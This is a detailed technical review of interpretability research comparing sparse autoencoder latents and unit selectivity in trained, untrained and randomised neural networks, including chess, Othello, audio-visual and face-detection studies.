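The gap reversed when the researchers set aside single-token latents, whose top 20 examples all peaked on the same token. The shuffled model had more of these, and they were trivial to explain because even their weakest activations were on that token. Among the remaining latents, the trained model's scored higher, while the shuffled model's scored about as badly as ordinary units. Sorting latents by type revealed a difference that the median hid, as token entropy did for Pythia.

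The scoring may have helped the shuffled model, because a third of the test passages contained the tokens that most activate a latent, but in other contexts. It is easy to score well on these passages if the latent is active on every "the", but hard if it is active on "the" only in mathematical writing, because the explanation then has to specify the context.

Two other measures did favour the trained model. One was a human rating, which gave up to 14 points for qualities such as the consistency and specificity of an interpretation. The other used each latent's explanation to predict which tokens the latent makes more likely to come next. Median accuracy was 0.74 for the trained model and 0.50, which is chance, for the shuffled one. A shuffled model is almost certain to fail this test because random weights determine how its latents affect the output. Up to three points of the human rating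 also depended on how well the interpretation fit the tokens the latent makes more likely, so part of the gap in that rating has the same cause.

### Chess and Othello

Board games allow a stricter test because researchers can write down in advance what a good latent might represent. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used two small transformers, one trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million randomly generated Othello games. In Othello, players place black and white discs on a 64-square board and capture the opponent's discs by trapping them between their own, which changes the captured discs' colour.

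Both networks read only lists of moves, so they have to keep track of every move so far to work out which pieces are where. The move that places an Othello disc doesn't determine its current colour, because the disc may change colour several times afterwards.

Karvonen and colleagues listed every combination of piece and square, such as "there is a white knight on f3". This gave 768 properties for chess and 128 for Othello. They trained SAEs on the activations after the sixth of eight layers, did the same for networks with random weights, and scored the SAEs in two ways:

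- **Coverage** finds the latent that best identifies each property, as measured by F1, and averages these best scores over all the properties.
- **Board reconstruction** uses 1,000 games to find latents that are right about some property at least 95% of the time when active. It then predicts the boards in 1,000 other games from those latents alone and calculates an F1 score for each board.

The results below are the best for each method. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations using the correct answers, so its result shows roughly how much board information they contain.

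| Score | SAE, random network | SAE, trained network | Linear probe, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, chess | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Coverage, Othello | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Board reconstruction, chess | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Board reconstruction, Othello | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Even the random networks' low scores probably overstate what their latents represent, because a latent that has nothing to do with the board still has coverage above zero. A latent that is active in a random half of positions has an F1 of 0.33 for a property that is true in a quarter of positions, and 0.07 for a property that is true in 4% of them. At most 32 of the 768 chess properties, or about 4%, can be true at once, while roughly a quarter of the Othello properties are true in an average position. This may be why the random Othello network has higher coverage than the random chess network.

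The random network's Othello reconstruction score of 0.08 also has a simple explanation, because it is about what the last move alone would provide. The last token names the square where a player has just put a disc. A set of latents that identified only this disc would have perfect precision but would miss every other disc on the board. Its F1, averaged over the relevant positions in a 60-move game, would be about 0.085.

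The trained networks' SAEs had only about half the coverage of the probes, and many of their latents reflected surface properties such as the presence of particular tokens. Such latents improve the coverage and reconstruction scores only if they predict the board. An SAE for the random chess network could be full of easily explained latents that each respond to one move and still have a reconstruction score near zero. The board-game result therefore doesn't contradict the high auto-interpretability scores for untrained language models.

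Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their measures depend on researchers' preconceptions, so a latent for a useful pattern that nobody listed would not raise the scores. They also listed strategic properties for chess, such as pins, where a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one behind it. They chose these properties using their own knowledge of the game and earlier work on the chess program AlphaZero.

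### Videos and sounds

In *Look, Listen and Learn*, Arandjelović and Zisserman (2017) trained a network to judge whether a video frame and a one-second sound clip came from the same moment of the same video. The network had separate parts for images and sounds, each ending in a layer of 512 units, and received no labels for what the videos showed. The top images for some units still showed one kind of thing, such as accordions, bowling alleys or lawnmowers.

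The researchers cited the dead salmon study and asked whether they had found these units only because they had looked at so many. To check, they used videos that people had already labelled, from 34 action classes such as playing the violin, shovelling snow and tap dancing. A class counted as covered if at least four of some unit's top five examples belonged to it. They also tried requiring only three.

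| | Trained, images | Trained, sounds | Untrained, images | Untrained, sounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four of the top five | 10 classes | 11 classes | 1 class | 1 class |
| Three of the top five | 23 classes | 20 classes | 4 classes | 3 classes |

Chance can explain most of the untrained network's results. If the 34 classes were equally common and each unit's five examples were random, the probability of at least three matching would be about 0.8% per unit. Across 512 units, this would cover about four classes, almost exactly as many as the untrained network covered under the looser rule. Under the stricter rule, random examples would cover even one class only about 6% of the time, so the one class covered in each untrained part may reflect a real regularity. The trained network's results are far above chance under both rules.

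This is one of the few comparisons that scores exemplar sets themselves, and its result is clear. But the rule covers only the 34 action classes. If an untrained unit's top five frames were all mostly green but showed different actions, a reader might find the set coherent, yet it would not count. *Network Dissection* likewise misses anything its image labels leave out. The comparison also favours the trained network, because the researchers chose actions that people can both see and hear, and recognising such things helps a network do the training task.

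Other results from the same experiments show that the untrained network kept some information about its inputs. Arandjelović and Zisserman trained a linear classifier on audio activations to sort recordings into 50 kinds of sound. It was right 62.5% of the time with an untrained network and 79.3% with a trained one, while guessing would give 2%. The trained network in this test had learned from a different collection of videos. A classifier that combines thousands of activations from an untrained network can therefore distinguish between inputs, even if few single units match a named class.

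### Faces in untrained image networks

In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) also chose a concept in advance, but found it in untrained networks. They wanted to know whether brains might have face-selective cells before any visual experience, and used untrained AlexNets as a model. They showed these networks images of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs, matched for properties such as brightness, contrast and size.

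The last convolutional layer has 43,264 units, counting each position in a map separately. On average, 250 of them (0.58%) responded significantly more to faces than to the other images. Baek and colleagues used a significance threshold of 0.001 without correcting for the number of units. If no unit had any preference, about 43 would pass the test by chance, and roughly half of those would favour faces, so chance alone doesn't explain the 250.

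The units responded less to scrambled faces, and to images that kept a face's texture but disrupted its overall form, than to intact faces, so they were not responding only to skin texture or isolated eyes and mouths. They also responded more to four further sets of faces, including computer-generated ones, than to non-face images. Varying the spread of the random weights between 5% and 200% of the usual value made little difference.

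The effect of training on this selectivity depended on the training images. After training on the ordinary ImageNet collection, which contains faces but has no class for them, face-selective units preferred faces less strongly than in the untrained network. Adding face images to the collection made the preference stronger than in the untrained network, but there still appeared to be fewer face-selective units.

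Baek and colleagues found selective units in untrained networks for things other than faces, but only for 39 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes they tested, including the gazania, a daisy-like flower. Classes with more selective units tended to have simple shapes, and their images clustered more tightly in the untrained network's activations (a correlation of 0.59). An untrained network seems more likely to have selective units for concepts whose images look like each other and unlike other images.

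Two studies from 2026 dispute the finding. Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, searched for units that prefer faces, bodies or scenes, using images with which neuroscientists locate the corresponding brain regions, and then checked the units on a second set of images. They found such units in a wide range of trained networks but in none of 20 untrained ones (four architectures with five random draws each).

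Dipani and Ratan Murty's main threshold was very strict, with a p-value of about 7 × 10⁻¹². Correcting a 0.05 threshold for 43,264 units would require only about 10⁻⁶, so untrained units could have a real but modest preference and still fail. Their results with a looser threshold of about 0.003 are more informative. Some untrained units then qualified, but their preferences didn't consistently carry over to the second set of images.

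Janini and Cichy (2026) got a similar result in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, using the same threshold as the 2021 study, 0.001. They found candidate face and scene units in an untrained ResNet-50, but these units lost their selectivity on two other image sets. In eight networks trained without labels, candidates from the final stage stayed selective on new images, but candidates from earlier layers did not. Trained networks can therefore also have preferences that fail on new images, and such preferences may be typical of any layer that still represents fairly simple properties of an image.

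Baek and colleagues had also tested new images, so the later results do conflict with theirs. This may be because the new sets they describe consist of faces, whereas the later studies also used new images for the other categories. A unit that responds weakly to something peculiar to the original hands, horns, flowers and chairs would still prefer new faces to those images, but might lose that preference when the comparison images changed. On balance, the later tests are better evidence about whether a unit detects faces in general.

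None of this shows what a face-selective unit's exemplar set would look like. A unit can respond slightly more to faces on average even when its top ten images show something else. Dipani and Ratan Murty point out that the definition of face selectivity covers both a unit that responds only to faces and one that responds to almost everything but a little more to faces.

### Open-ended explanations and concepts fixed in advance

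In an auto-interpretability test, a language model chooses the concept after seeing a latent's examples, and a single word is often good enough. In the board-game and video tests, researchers chose the concepts before looking at any unit or latent.

| Test | Who chose the concept | Could a simple property of the input give it away? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia latents (Heap and colleagues) | A language model, after seeing examples | Yes, often a single token | Trained and untrained averages were similar in many settings |
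| One-layer transformer, automated score | A language model, after seeing examples | Yes, often a single token | The shuffled model had the higher median |
| Board positions (Karvonen and colleagues) | Researchers, in advance | Mostly no | The trained networks were far ahead |
| Action classes (Arandjelović and Zisserman) | Researchers, in advance | Mostly no | The trained network was far ahead |
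| Faces (Baek and colleagues) | Researchers, in advance | Partly, through a simple shape | Untrained networks had selective units |
| Faces, with new images of every category (Janini and Cichy) | Researchers, in advance | Less easily | Only the trained networks' units held up |

The face results show that choosing the concept beforehand isn't enough. A researcher who searches 43,264 units for a match to one concept has many chances to succeed, just as an explaining model can try many concepts on one latent. The concept must also be one that simple properties of the input don't reveal. "This passage contains the word *vegetables*" would be a poor choice for a language model, even if a researcher had chosen it beforehand.

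Even a large search doesn't find good matches in an untrained network when the concept is demanding enough. Karvonen and colleagues' coverage score uses the best combination of latent and activation threshold for each board property, chosen from thousands of latents and ten thresholds, yet the random chess network scored only 0.11.

A latent can get full marks on an open-ended test even if it reveals nothing about training. Fixed lists have the opposite problem, since a latent with a perfectly consistent pattern can score zero because that pattern isn't on the list. An untrained network could therefore score low on a fixed list even if its exemplar sets would look coherent to a reader.

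### Could size, depth or data explain the difference?

Heap and colleagues suggest that model size may explain why their result differs from the one-layer experiment. They report that randomized versions of small models such as Pythia-70M had relatively low auto-interpretability scores, and that the gap narrowed in larger models. But the one-layer model was the smallest of all, and its shuffled version had the higher median, so the two results show little disagreement on automated scores for size to explain. Size doesn't easily explain the board-game result either. Those transformers had eight layers and 512 coordinates per activation, which makes them closer to Pythia-70M than to the billion-parameter models, yet the board-game scores differed between trained and random weights by a very large margin.

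Depth is a more serious confound, because a trained network needs some layers to compute anything its input doesn't already provide. Karvonen and colleagues took activations from the sixth of eight layers, Arandjelović and Zisserman used the last layer of each part of their network, and Janini and Cichy's candidates held up only in the final stage. The same tests might have found much smaller differences nearer the input. But the share of face-selective units also rose with depth in Baek and colleagues' untrained AlexNets, from 0.008% in the first convolutional layer to 0.58% in the fifth. Depth can't be the whole explanation, because Heap and colleagues also examined late layers, and their average scores still didn't separate the trained and untrained models.

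Heap and colleagues attribute the board-game result to the data. They argue that language is sparse, since a concept such as "serendipitous" appears only rarely, and that this sparse structure lines up with meaning. An untrained network could then pass that structure on to an SAE. But useful concepts in board games needn't be rare, and they give the example of the knight fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once.

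The argument about rarity doesn't fit the chess scores well. At most 4% of the piece-and-square properties are true at any time, and many are true much less often than that, yet the random network's SAE found hardly any of them. The argument about meaning fits better, because a board position never appears in the input, whereas a word often appears as its own token. If that argument is right, the difference in data is much the same as the difference in what the tests measure.

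Running both kinds of test on the same SAEs would help to separate the two possible reasons for the disagreement. A language model could write open-ended explanations for the latents of the random chess network. If those explanations scored as well as the trained network's, perhaps because many latents responded to single moves, the type of test would be the main reason. If they scored near chance, that would favour the view that language has a structure that chess notation lacks.

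## Why would an untrained network contain readable features?

Text is already divided into words when it enters an untrained network. Each word has its own fixed vector, which random layers alter but do not erase. An SAE can therefore find a latent for "vegetables" even though the network has learned nothing about vegetables. Heap and colleagues also suggest, more generally, that random layers may preserve sparse structure already in their input or may add such structure themselves.

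### One word, one vector

In an untrained model, each token's embedding is random but fixed, so "vegetables" has the same embedding in a recipe and in a news report. The residual stream starts as this embedding, and each layer adds its output to the stream.

A made-up network with four tokens and two coordinates per token illustrates the consequence. Its one layer turns x into x + Wx, where each entry of W is 1 or −1, chosen by coin toss. Both rows of W came out as (1, −1). For the token "vegetables", x is (2, 1), so each row gives 2 − 1 = 1, and the layer outputs (2, 1) + (1, 1) = (3, 2).

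| Token | Embedding x | Wx | x + Wx | Score of x along (2, 1) | Score of x + Wx along (−1, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vegetables | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (3, 2) | 5 | 5 |
| the | (−1, 2) | (−3, −3) | (−4, −1) | 0 | 0 |
| trainers | (−2, −1) | (−1, −1) | (−3, −2) | −5 | −5 |
| of | (1, −2) | (3, 3) | (4, 1) | 0 | 0 |

Before the layer, a latent with the encoder vector (2, 1) and an offset of −3 is active only on "vegetables". After the layer, a latent with the encoder vector (−1, 4) and the same offset is also active only on "vegetables", because it gives every word exactly the same score as before. In general, the layer multiplies each vector x by a matrix M = I + W, where I is the matrix that leaves vectors unchanged. If e is the old encoder vector, then the new encoder vector (M⁻¹)ᵀe gives Mx the same score that e gave x. This calculation doesn't use the meanings of the words, and it works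 whenever M has an inverse, as nearly every random square matrix does.

A real layer also has nonlinear steps, and its attention adds information from earlier tokens, so the vector for "vegetables" varies somewhat with its context. In the example, the latent would still pick out the word as long as the context moved every score by less than 2. Larger spaces tolerate more variation because random vectors in them are closer to perpendicular. In 4,096 dimensions, two random vectors typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.016 of zero, and the closest of 50,000 random vectors to a given one would have a similarity of only about 0.07.

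The examples from Heap and colleagues include latents that respond to a single word very late in the network. In layer 20 of the re-randomized Pythia-6.9B, one latent responds to "Stark" in Starkville, in the company name Stark Raving Solutions, and in the name of the superhero Tony Stark. Heap and colleagues did not measure how much of each embedding remains at each depth.

A token can also be part of a word, and a latent for such a token can look like a rule of grammar. In layer 12 of the model with its initial weights, one latent's top passages contain "mobster", "gangster", "pollster", "roadster" and "hamster". Llama's explanation described a suffix for people, places or things connected with some activity, and the explanation scored 0.933. That description fits "mobster", but "ster" is not a suffix in "hamster". The latent responds to the letters "ster" because they form a token.

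Token identity may also explain the latents that respond to several unrelated words. These SAEs keep 32 latents active on every token. If each of about 50,000 tokens always activated its own set of 32, there would be 1.6 million token-latent pairs, an average of about six tokens for each of the 262,144 latents. Tokens would then share latents even though latents outnumber tokens. One latent in layer 4 of the re-randomized model responds to both "audio" and "laid", as in "laid back sweatshirts". With random embeddings, that pairing would be due to chance.

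### What the noise control removes

This explanation requires a token to have the same vector each time it appears, and the noise control removes that consistency. In the four-token example, "vegetables" might enter as (2, 1) the first time and (−2, −1) the next. Its scores after the layer would be 5 and −5. No other encoder vector could pick out the word reliably either, because the word's next vector could be anything.

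Two of the untrained versions of Pythia have random embeddings that stay fixed, and their latents are readable. An SAE can therefore find readable latents even when the embeddings contain no information about meaning, as long as each token's embedding is the same each time.

But the control also differs from those versions because it keeps the trained weights. It removes all information about the text, including word order and context, so its chance-level scores can't show that token identity alone makes the other latents readable. Latents such as the one for "Stark" are better evidence for that.

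### Do random layers preserve sparse structure?

Token identity is a special case of the first general explanation. Heap and colleagues start with an input of the form

x = Dz + ε,

which is Korznikov and colleagues' formula for superposition in matrix form: the columns of D are the feature directions, z lists their strengths, and ε is a little added noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

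Wx = (WD)z + Wε.

Wx has the same form as x. The directions are now the columns of WD, and the noise has covariance WΣWᵀ instead of Σ, but z hasn't changed, so the same features are active. An SAE that could find them in x may also find them in Wx, provided that W hasn't pushed their directions too close together, which a large random matrix rarely does. The cosine similarity of two perpendicular vectors is typically within about 0.016 of zero after they are multiplied by a Gaussian matrix with 4,096 rows, and usually within about 0.09 after 32 such multiplications.

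In the four-token example, D holds the four embeddings and z has a single 1, marking the current token. In *jake mendel s shortform*, Mendel points out that the embeddings always give one sparse description of the activations in this way. He finds that description unsatisfying for a trained model, because training gives the embeddings some structure of their own, which could consist of sparse features that aren't tokens.

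If trained embeddings contain a "food" direction shared by "vegetables" and "lentils", random layers should preserve that direction too. The version of Pythia with trained embeddings and random layers might then have latents for groups of related words. There is little sign of this in its published latents, since most respond to about as few tokens as those of the fully random versions.

### Do random layers add sparse structure?

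The derivation covers only matrix multiplication, but real layers also contain nonlinear functions. To see what these do, Heap and colleagues made 10,000 samples from three sparse features squeezed into two dimensions. The plotted samples formed arms, each made up of points where one feature was much stronger than the others. After the samples passed through a small random network with a ReLU, the arms remained, with fewer points between them. This suggested the second explanation, that random networks can make their input sparser.

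They tested it on a larger scale with 512 random feature directions in 256 dimensions. Each sample combined about five features on average, at random strengths. They passed the samples through a two-layer random network with 1,024 hidden units and trained separate SAEs on the inputs and the outputs. As a control, they did the same with Gaussian noise that had the same mean and standard deviation as the samples.

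On the inputs, SAEs recovered the true feature directions almost perfectly, given enough latents and a suitable sparsity penalty. The outputs have no list of true directions to check against, so the researchers tested them indirectly, by varying the penalty and comparing how much variance an SAE could explain at each level of sparsity. An SAE should need few active latents to explain data built from a few features at a time.

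In this test, SAEs needed much less latent activity to explain inputs made from sparse features than to explain noise. The gap was much smaller for the network's outputs, though it should have stayed large if the random network had only preserved the structure in its input. Heap and colleagues conclude that the outputs of such networks seem to be fairly sparse whatever the input.

A weakness of the measure is that data can be easy to reconstruct without containing sparse features. If all the activations lay along a single line, an SAE could reconstruct them with one active latent at a time, although there would be only one feature and no superposition. A random network might concentrate its outputs in a few dimensions and look sparse for that reason. Gaussian noise with the same covariance as the outputs would be a useful extra control.

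The researchers expected the Gaussian activations in Pythia's noise control to become easier to reconstruct as they passed through successive layers. Instead, the SAEs' reconstruction errors for the control tended to rise with depth, while those for the other versions tended to fall. Passing noise through layers therefore doesn't always make it easier to reconstruct. This is a reason for caution about the second explanation, but it doesn't refute it, since the control has trained weights.

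### From toy data to words

Heap and colleagues repeated the test on GloVe, a set of pretrained vectors for about 400,000 words. SAEs represented the GloVe vectors more sparsely than they did matching Gaussian noise, but the gap was smaller than for the toy inputs. Both the GloVe vectors and the noise became easier to represent sparsely after passing through a random network. This again favours the second explanation, though the word-vector test used only one random seed.

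This experiment leaves out word frequency. GloVe has one vector per word, so "the" and "serendipitous" count equally, whereas "the" appears far more often in real text. This matters most for the fully random models. Their embeddings are Gaussian vectors, much like the control in this experiment, so the embeddings have no sparse structure of their own. The sparsity in those models comes from the text, which has one token at each position and repeats common tokens often.

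The researchers found some support for both explanations and left open which matters more in random transformers. Preservation is enough to explain one-word latents, since a word's vector only has to remain distinguishable. If random layers also add sparsity, that could help explain why SAEs reconstruct the activations of untrained models so well.

### Token-bound latents in trained models

Even in trained models, the data lead SAEs to learn latents for single tokens. *Tokenized SAEs* (Dooms and Wilhelm, 2025) studies a public set of SAEs for GPT-2 small and estimates that 35% to 45% of the latents mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs of tokens.

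Dooms and Wilhelm give two reasons. First, some short sequences are more than a million times as common in the training text as an arbitrary sequence of the same length. An SAE is trained to minimise its average error, and reconstructing those common sequences well reduces that error most. Its error was lower for common tokens than for rare ones. Second, the last few tokens largely determine an activation. When Dooms and Wilhelm gave GPT-2 small only the last three tokens of a text, its activations generally stayed close to those for the full text. They also compared activations from 38,000 prompts with activations from single tokens. At every layer they tested, the closest single-token activation was very similar to the prompt's, and the activation for the prompt's final token was often nearly the closest.

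Some latents don't depend on short sequences. In layer 8 of GPT-2 small, a minority responded to none of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and these seemed to have more interesting meanings. A newer study of trained models, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), found that between 30% and 78% of the top-ranked latents, depending on the model, layer and text, each got more than half of their total activation from their own top 30 tokens.

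Dooms and Wilhelm propose adding a lookup table to the SAE. The table stores a vector for each token and adds it to the reconstruction, so the latents only need to represent what the token alone doesn't explain. SAEs with the table reached the same reconstruction quality with about 25% fewer active latents. In a blind comparison of 20 latents from each SAE, the average complexity rating on a five-point scale rose from 1.1 to 2.9 for one design and from 1.7 to 3.0 for another. They warn that the sample is small.

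Adding a lookup table to an SAE for a re-randomized model would also directly test the token-identity explanation. If the explanation is right, most of the readable latents should disappear, because the table would already represent individual tokens. Any that remained would need another explanation, such as random attention mixing neighbouring words in a consistent way.

### What random layers can do with trained embeddings

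Random layers can do more than pass words along. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze a transformer's layers at their random initial weights and trained only the embeddings and the output matrix, which turns final activations into predictions. With two layers and 1,024 coordinates per activation, these networks solved four tasks perfectly: adding numbers modulo 199, retrieving the value paired with a marker earlier in the input, adding ten-digit numbers, and checking whether parentheses balance.

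The table gives median accuracy on new examples over ten random starts. All the networks in it have random, frozen layers.

| Task | Embeddings and output trained, 1,024 coordinates | Embeddings and output trained, 16 coordinates | Only output trained, 1,024 coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Retrieval | 100% | 7.5% | 17.7% |
| Ten-digit addition | 100% | 26.6% | 27.3% |
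| Balanced parentheses | 100% | 87.3% | 92.3% |

Zhong and Andreas explain this by "subspace selection". A wide random network transforms different parts of its activation space in different ways, and training the embeddings moves the input into a small part where the layers already do something useful. When they trained random networks to imitate another small transformer, the error rose sharply as the target's width grew from 12 to 32 coordinates, which is expected if only small subspaces are available.

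The method is much less effective when a task requires storing a lot of information. In one test, networks with random layers memorized about 5% of a set of arbitrary pairings, compared with about 80% for fully trained networks. A network with random layers that was trained on simple children's stories wrote mostly grammatical sentences that stayed roughly on topic but made little sense. It needed about 10 million trained parameters to predict text as well as a fully trained network with 0.7 million.

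These results don't explain the latents in untrained Pythia. As Heap and colleagues point out, the embeddings in their third version were trained with the original layers, not the random ones that replaced them, so nothing has steered the input towards a useful subspace. The last column of the table is a closer comparison because training only the output matrix, like training an SAE, changes how the network is read but not its input. On modular addition, this gave 0.4% accuracy, about the same as guessing among 199 answers.

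### Is a one-word latent a real finding?

One reply to the untrained-network results is that the SAE correctly detects something the network computes. The network gives "vegetables" a consistent vector and carries it to layer 24, where the latent detects it. This computation is trivial, but an SAE that failed to find it would miss part of what the network does.

This is largely right as a defence of SAEs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), a study of how SAEs change with the random seed, found that the stable features of trained models included single words, groups of synonyms and broader concepts, while the unstable ones included punctuation and fragments of words. A latent for a single word can therefore be a repeatable finding about a model's activations.

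This is more doubtful as a finding about the network's computation. Anyone could predict when the "vegetables" latent is active by searching the text for the word, without running the network. Changing the latent would probably change the network's output, but that output was never a useful prediction, so there would be no function for the change to explain.

The reply also concedes that if random layers produce accurate one-word latents, finding one in a trained model is no evidence that training created it. Latents that depend on context, such as EleutherAI's "stop" feature, are harder to dismiss this way, although random attention might occasionally combine neighbouring words too.

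Zhong and Andreas's networks would be a good test of what SAEs can detect beyond token identity. Their layers are random, yet they do arithmetic with the right embeddings, and some have the same recognisable attention patterns as trained networks. Zhong and Andreas suggest applying learned dictionaries and automated labelling to them. If the resulting latents corresponded to steps in the addition and not just to the input digits, the SAE would have detected a nontrivial computation in untrained layers.

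## What if the network is trained but the dictionary is random?

The experiments on untrained networks randomised the model's weights and trained the SAE as usual. Korznikov and colleagues instead took two trained models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, and held part of each SAE at or near random values while training the rest. The best of these frozen baselines came close to fully trained SAEs on several standard measures. But most of the baselines could still learn which passages activate each latent. In the one baseline where this was set at random, far fewer latents were readable.

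### What each baseline can still learn

A latent's exemplar set depends on its encoder vector. The Frozen Decoder fixes the decoder vectors at random values, and the Soft-Frozen Decoder keeps each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Both let training set the encoder vectors freely. For Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents and 2,304 coordinates per activation, that is about 170 million trainable weights. A coherent exemplar set from either baseline is therefore a product of training, even if the latent's decoder vector is random.

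In the Frozen Encoder baseline, each latent responds to a random direction. Of the three baselines, it is the closest to the plain random directions that people and language models judged in earlier experiments.

Random directions can be drawn in two ways here. One makes every direction equally likely. The other samples vectors from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance as the model's real activations, so they tend to point where the activations vary most. For their main results, Korznikov and colleagues used whichever method worked better for each baseline, which was the covariance-matched Gaussian for the Frozen Decoder and equally likely directions for the other two. The Frozen Decoder therefore contains some information about the trained model before its own training starts. In layer 12 of Gemma, this information raised explained variance from 0.43 to 0.57.

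The researchers trained SAEs on layers 12 and 19 of Gemma's 26 layers and on layer 16 of Llama's 32. Training each SAE on 500 million tokens of web text took about 12 hours on one graphics processor. They concentrated on two recent designs. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. They varied the average number of active latents per token from 80 to 320 and gave the most detailed results for 160.

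### Scores on the standard tests

These are the scores for BatchTopK SAEs in layer 12 of Gemma.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

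According to the paper's abstract, the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). Each baseline figure is the best score any baseline got on that measure, and no single baseline achieves all three. The 0.69 for probing comes from the Frozen Decoder, which does badly at causal editing, and the 0.73 for causal editing comes from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, whose probing accuracy is only 0.66.

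The Soft-Frozen Decoder's explained variance also looks close to the full SAE's, but it leaves 45% more variance unexplained (0.215 against 0.148). The other two baselines leave at least about three times as much unexplained as the full SAE. Still, the Soft-Frozen SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as fully trained SAEs of the older ReLU design. Evidently, an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well even when its decoder directions aren't learned freely.

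The probing test checks whether single latents correspond to concepts such as sentiment or the language of a text. For each concept, it selects the latents whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the concept, then trains a simple classifier on the best one or five. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5, so the raw accuracies understate the gaps between the SAEs. With one latent, the Frozen Decoder achieved 87% of the full SAE's improvement over guessing, the Soft-Frozen Decoder 72% and the Frozen Encoder 62%. With five latents, the figures were 85%, 64% and 66%, in the same order.

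Some individual results are more favorable to the baselines. With the JumpReLU design, a Frozen Decoder whose vectors were chosen without any information about the activations had a one-latent accuracy of 0.702, against 0.704 for the full SAE. With five latents, its accuracy was 0.771, against 0.843 for the full SAE. The full SAE had the best five-latent accuracy in every combination of model, layer and design.

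Korznikov and colleagues attribute the baselines' probing results to the size of the dictionary, since a few of 73,728 latents will match any given concept by chance. The Frozen Encoder's results support this explanation. Its latents respond to random directions, yet picking the best one for each concept recovered more than half of the full SAE's advantage. The explanation doesn't fit the Frozen Decoder as well, because training determined when its latents were active.

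### Causal editing works at only one of the three layers

The causal editing test, called RAVEL, starts from a fact such as Paris being in France. It passes the activation for "Paris" through the SAE, replaces the values of some latents with their values for "Tokyo", and lets the model continue from the result. A trained mask selects which latents to replace. A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but doesn't change its answer about the language spoken in Paris. The score is the average of how often the chosen attribute changes and how often the others stay the same.

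An edit that does nothing scores 0 on the first rate and 1 on the second, for an average of 0.5. An edit that changes every attribute also averages 0.5. In layer 12 of Gemma, the Frozen Decoder's gain over 0.5 was only a quarter of the full SAE's, although Korznikov and colleagues describe its performance as surprisingly good. The Frozen Encoder's gain was 64% of the full SAE's, and the Soft-Frozen Decoder did as well as the full SAE.

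In layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama, every score lies between 0.48 and 0.54, including those of the fully trained SAEs. The best baseline comes within 3% of the full SAE in each case (others score up to 10% lower), but this is weak evidence that it matches, because the full SAE itself barely improves on a useless edit. The scores may be low because by those layers the model has already copied facts about Paris to later tokens, where an edit to "Paris" can't change them.

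Layer 12 of Gemma does not have this problem. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports the two rates separately for a different SAE, trained on rescaled activations from the same layer. Edits changed the chosen attribute at a rate of 0.70 and left the others unchanged at a rate of 0.74, so they were both effective and fairly precise. The claim that frozen SAEs can match trained ones at causal editing therefore rests on one layer of one model, and on the baseline with the most freedom to learn.

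### Which latents were readable?

To measure interpretability, Korznikov and colleagues sampled 200 latents from each SAE, leaving out those that were almost never active. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote a description of each latent from up to 15 of the passages that activated it most strongly. It then used the description to predict which of 100 new passages activated the latent. Half of them did, at various strengths. The score is the model's accuracy on these predictions, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

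BatchTopK latents scored 0.90 on average in the fully trained SAE and 0.88 with the Soft-Frozen Decoder. With the Frozen Encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. At least two-thirds must have done so in the fully trained SAE, because the average could not reach 0.90 if more than a third scored 0.7 or lower.

The Frozen Encoder result bears most directly on exemplar sets. It agrees with Shen's finding that random directions sometimes yield usable names, but much less often than SAE latents do. A single readable latent is therefore weak evidence that training determined its direction, though a dictionary in which most latents are readable is stronger evidence, at least under this test.

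The researchers also looked through the best-scoring latents from the frozen SAEs. Their published examples, from the Soft-Frozen Decoder and the Frozen Encoder, include latents for words expressing kindness, references to future events and deadlines, and names of sports teams. These go beyond the single words that dominate in untrained networks, as one would expect, because the underlying model is trained and its activations already reflect meaning. Since the examples come from the best-scoring latents, they show what a frozen SAE can produce but not what is typical of one.

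The two decoder baselines raise a different problem with relying on exemplar sets. The examples describe a latent's encoder vector but guarantee nothing about its decoder vector. A researcher might find a latent whose examples all concern deadlines, then add its decoder vector to the model's activations, expecting the output to focus more on deadlines. If the decoder vector is random, the researcher could not tell that from the examples.

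### How large a gap can these tests detect?

Korznikov and colleagues compared the full SAEs with the baselines using Welch's t-test, which compares the averages of two groups without assuming that the groups have equal variance. Each measure had 30 comparisons, covering five frozen versions (counting both kinds of random vector) for each of two designs at three layers. All 30 differences in explained variance were significant, as were 20 or 21 of the 30 differences on each of the other two measures, one-latent probing and causal editing. It is therefore a poor description to say that the baselines as a group "match" the full SAEs.

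In the JumpReLU results for Llama, as usual, every frozen version except the Soft-Frozen Decoder was significantly worse than the full SAE at both one-latent probing and causal editing. One of them, a Frozen Decoder, had failed to train at all, with an explained variance of zero and a probing accuracy of exactly 0.5. The Soft-Frozen Decoder was significantly worse only at reconstruction.

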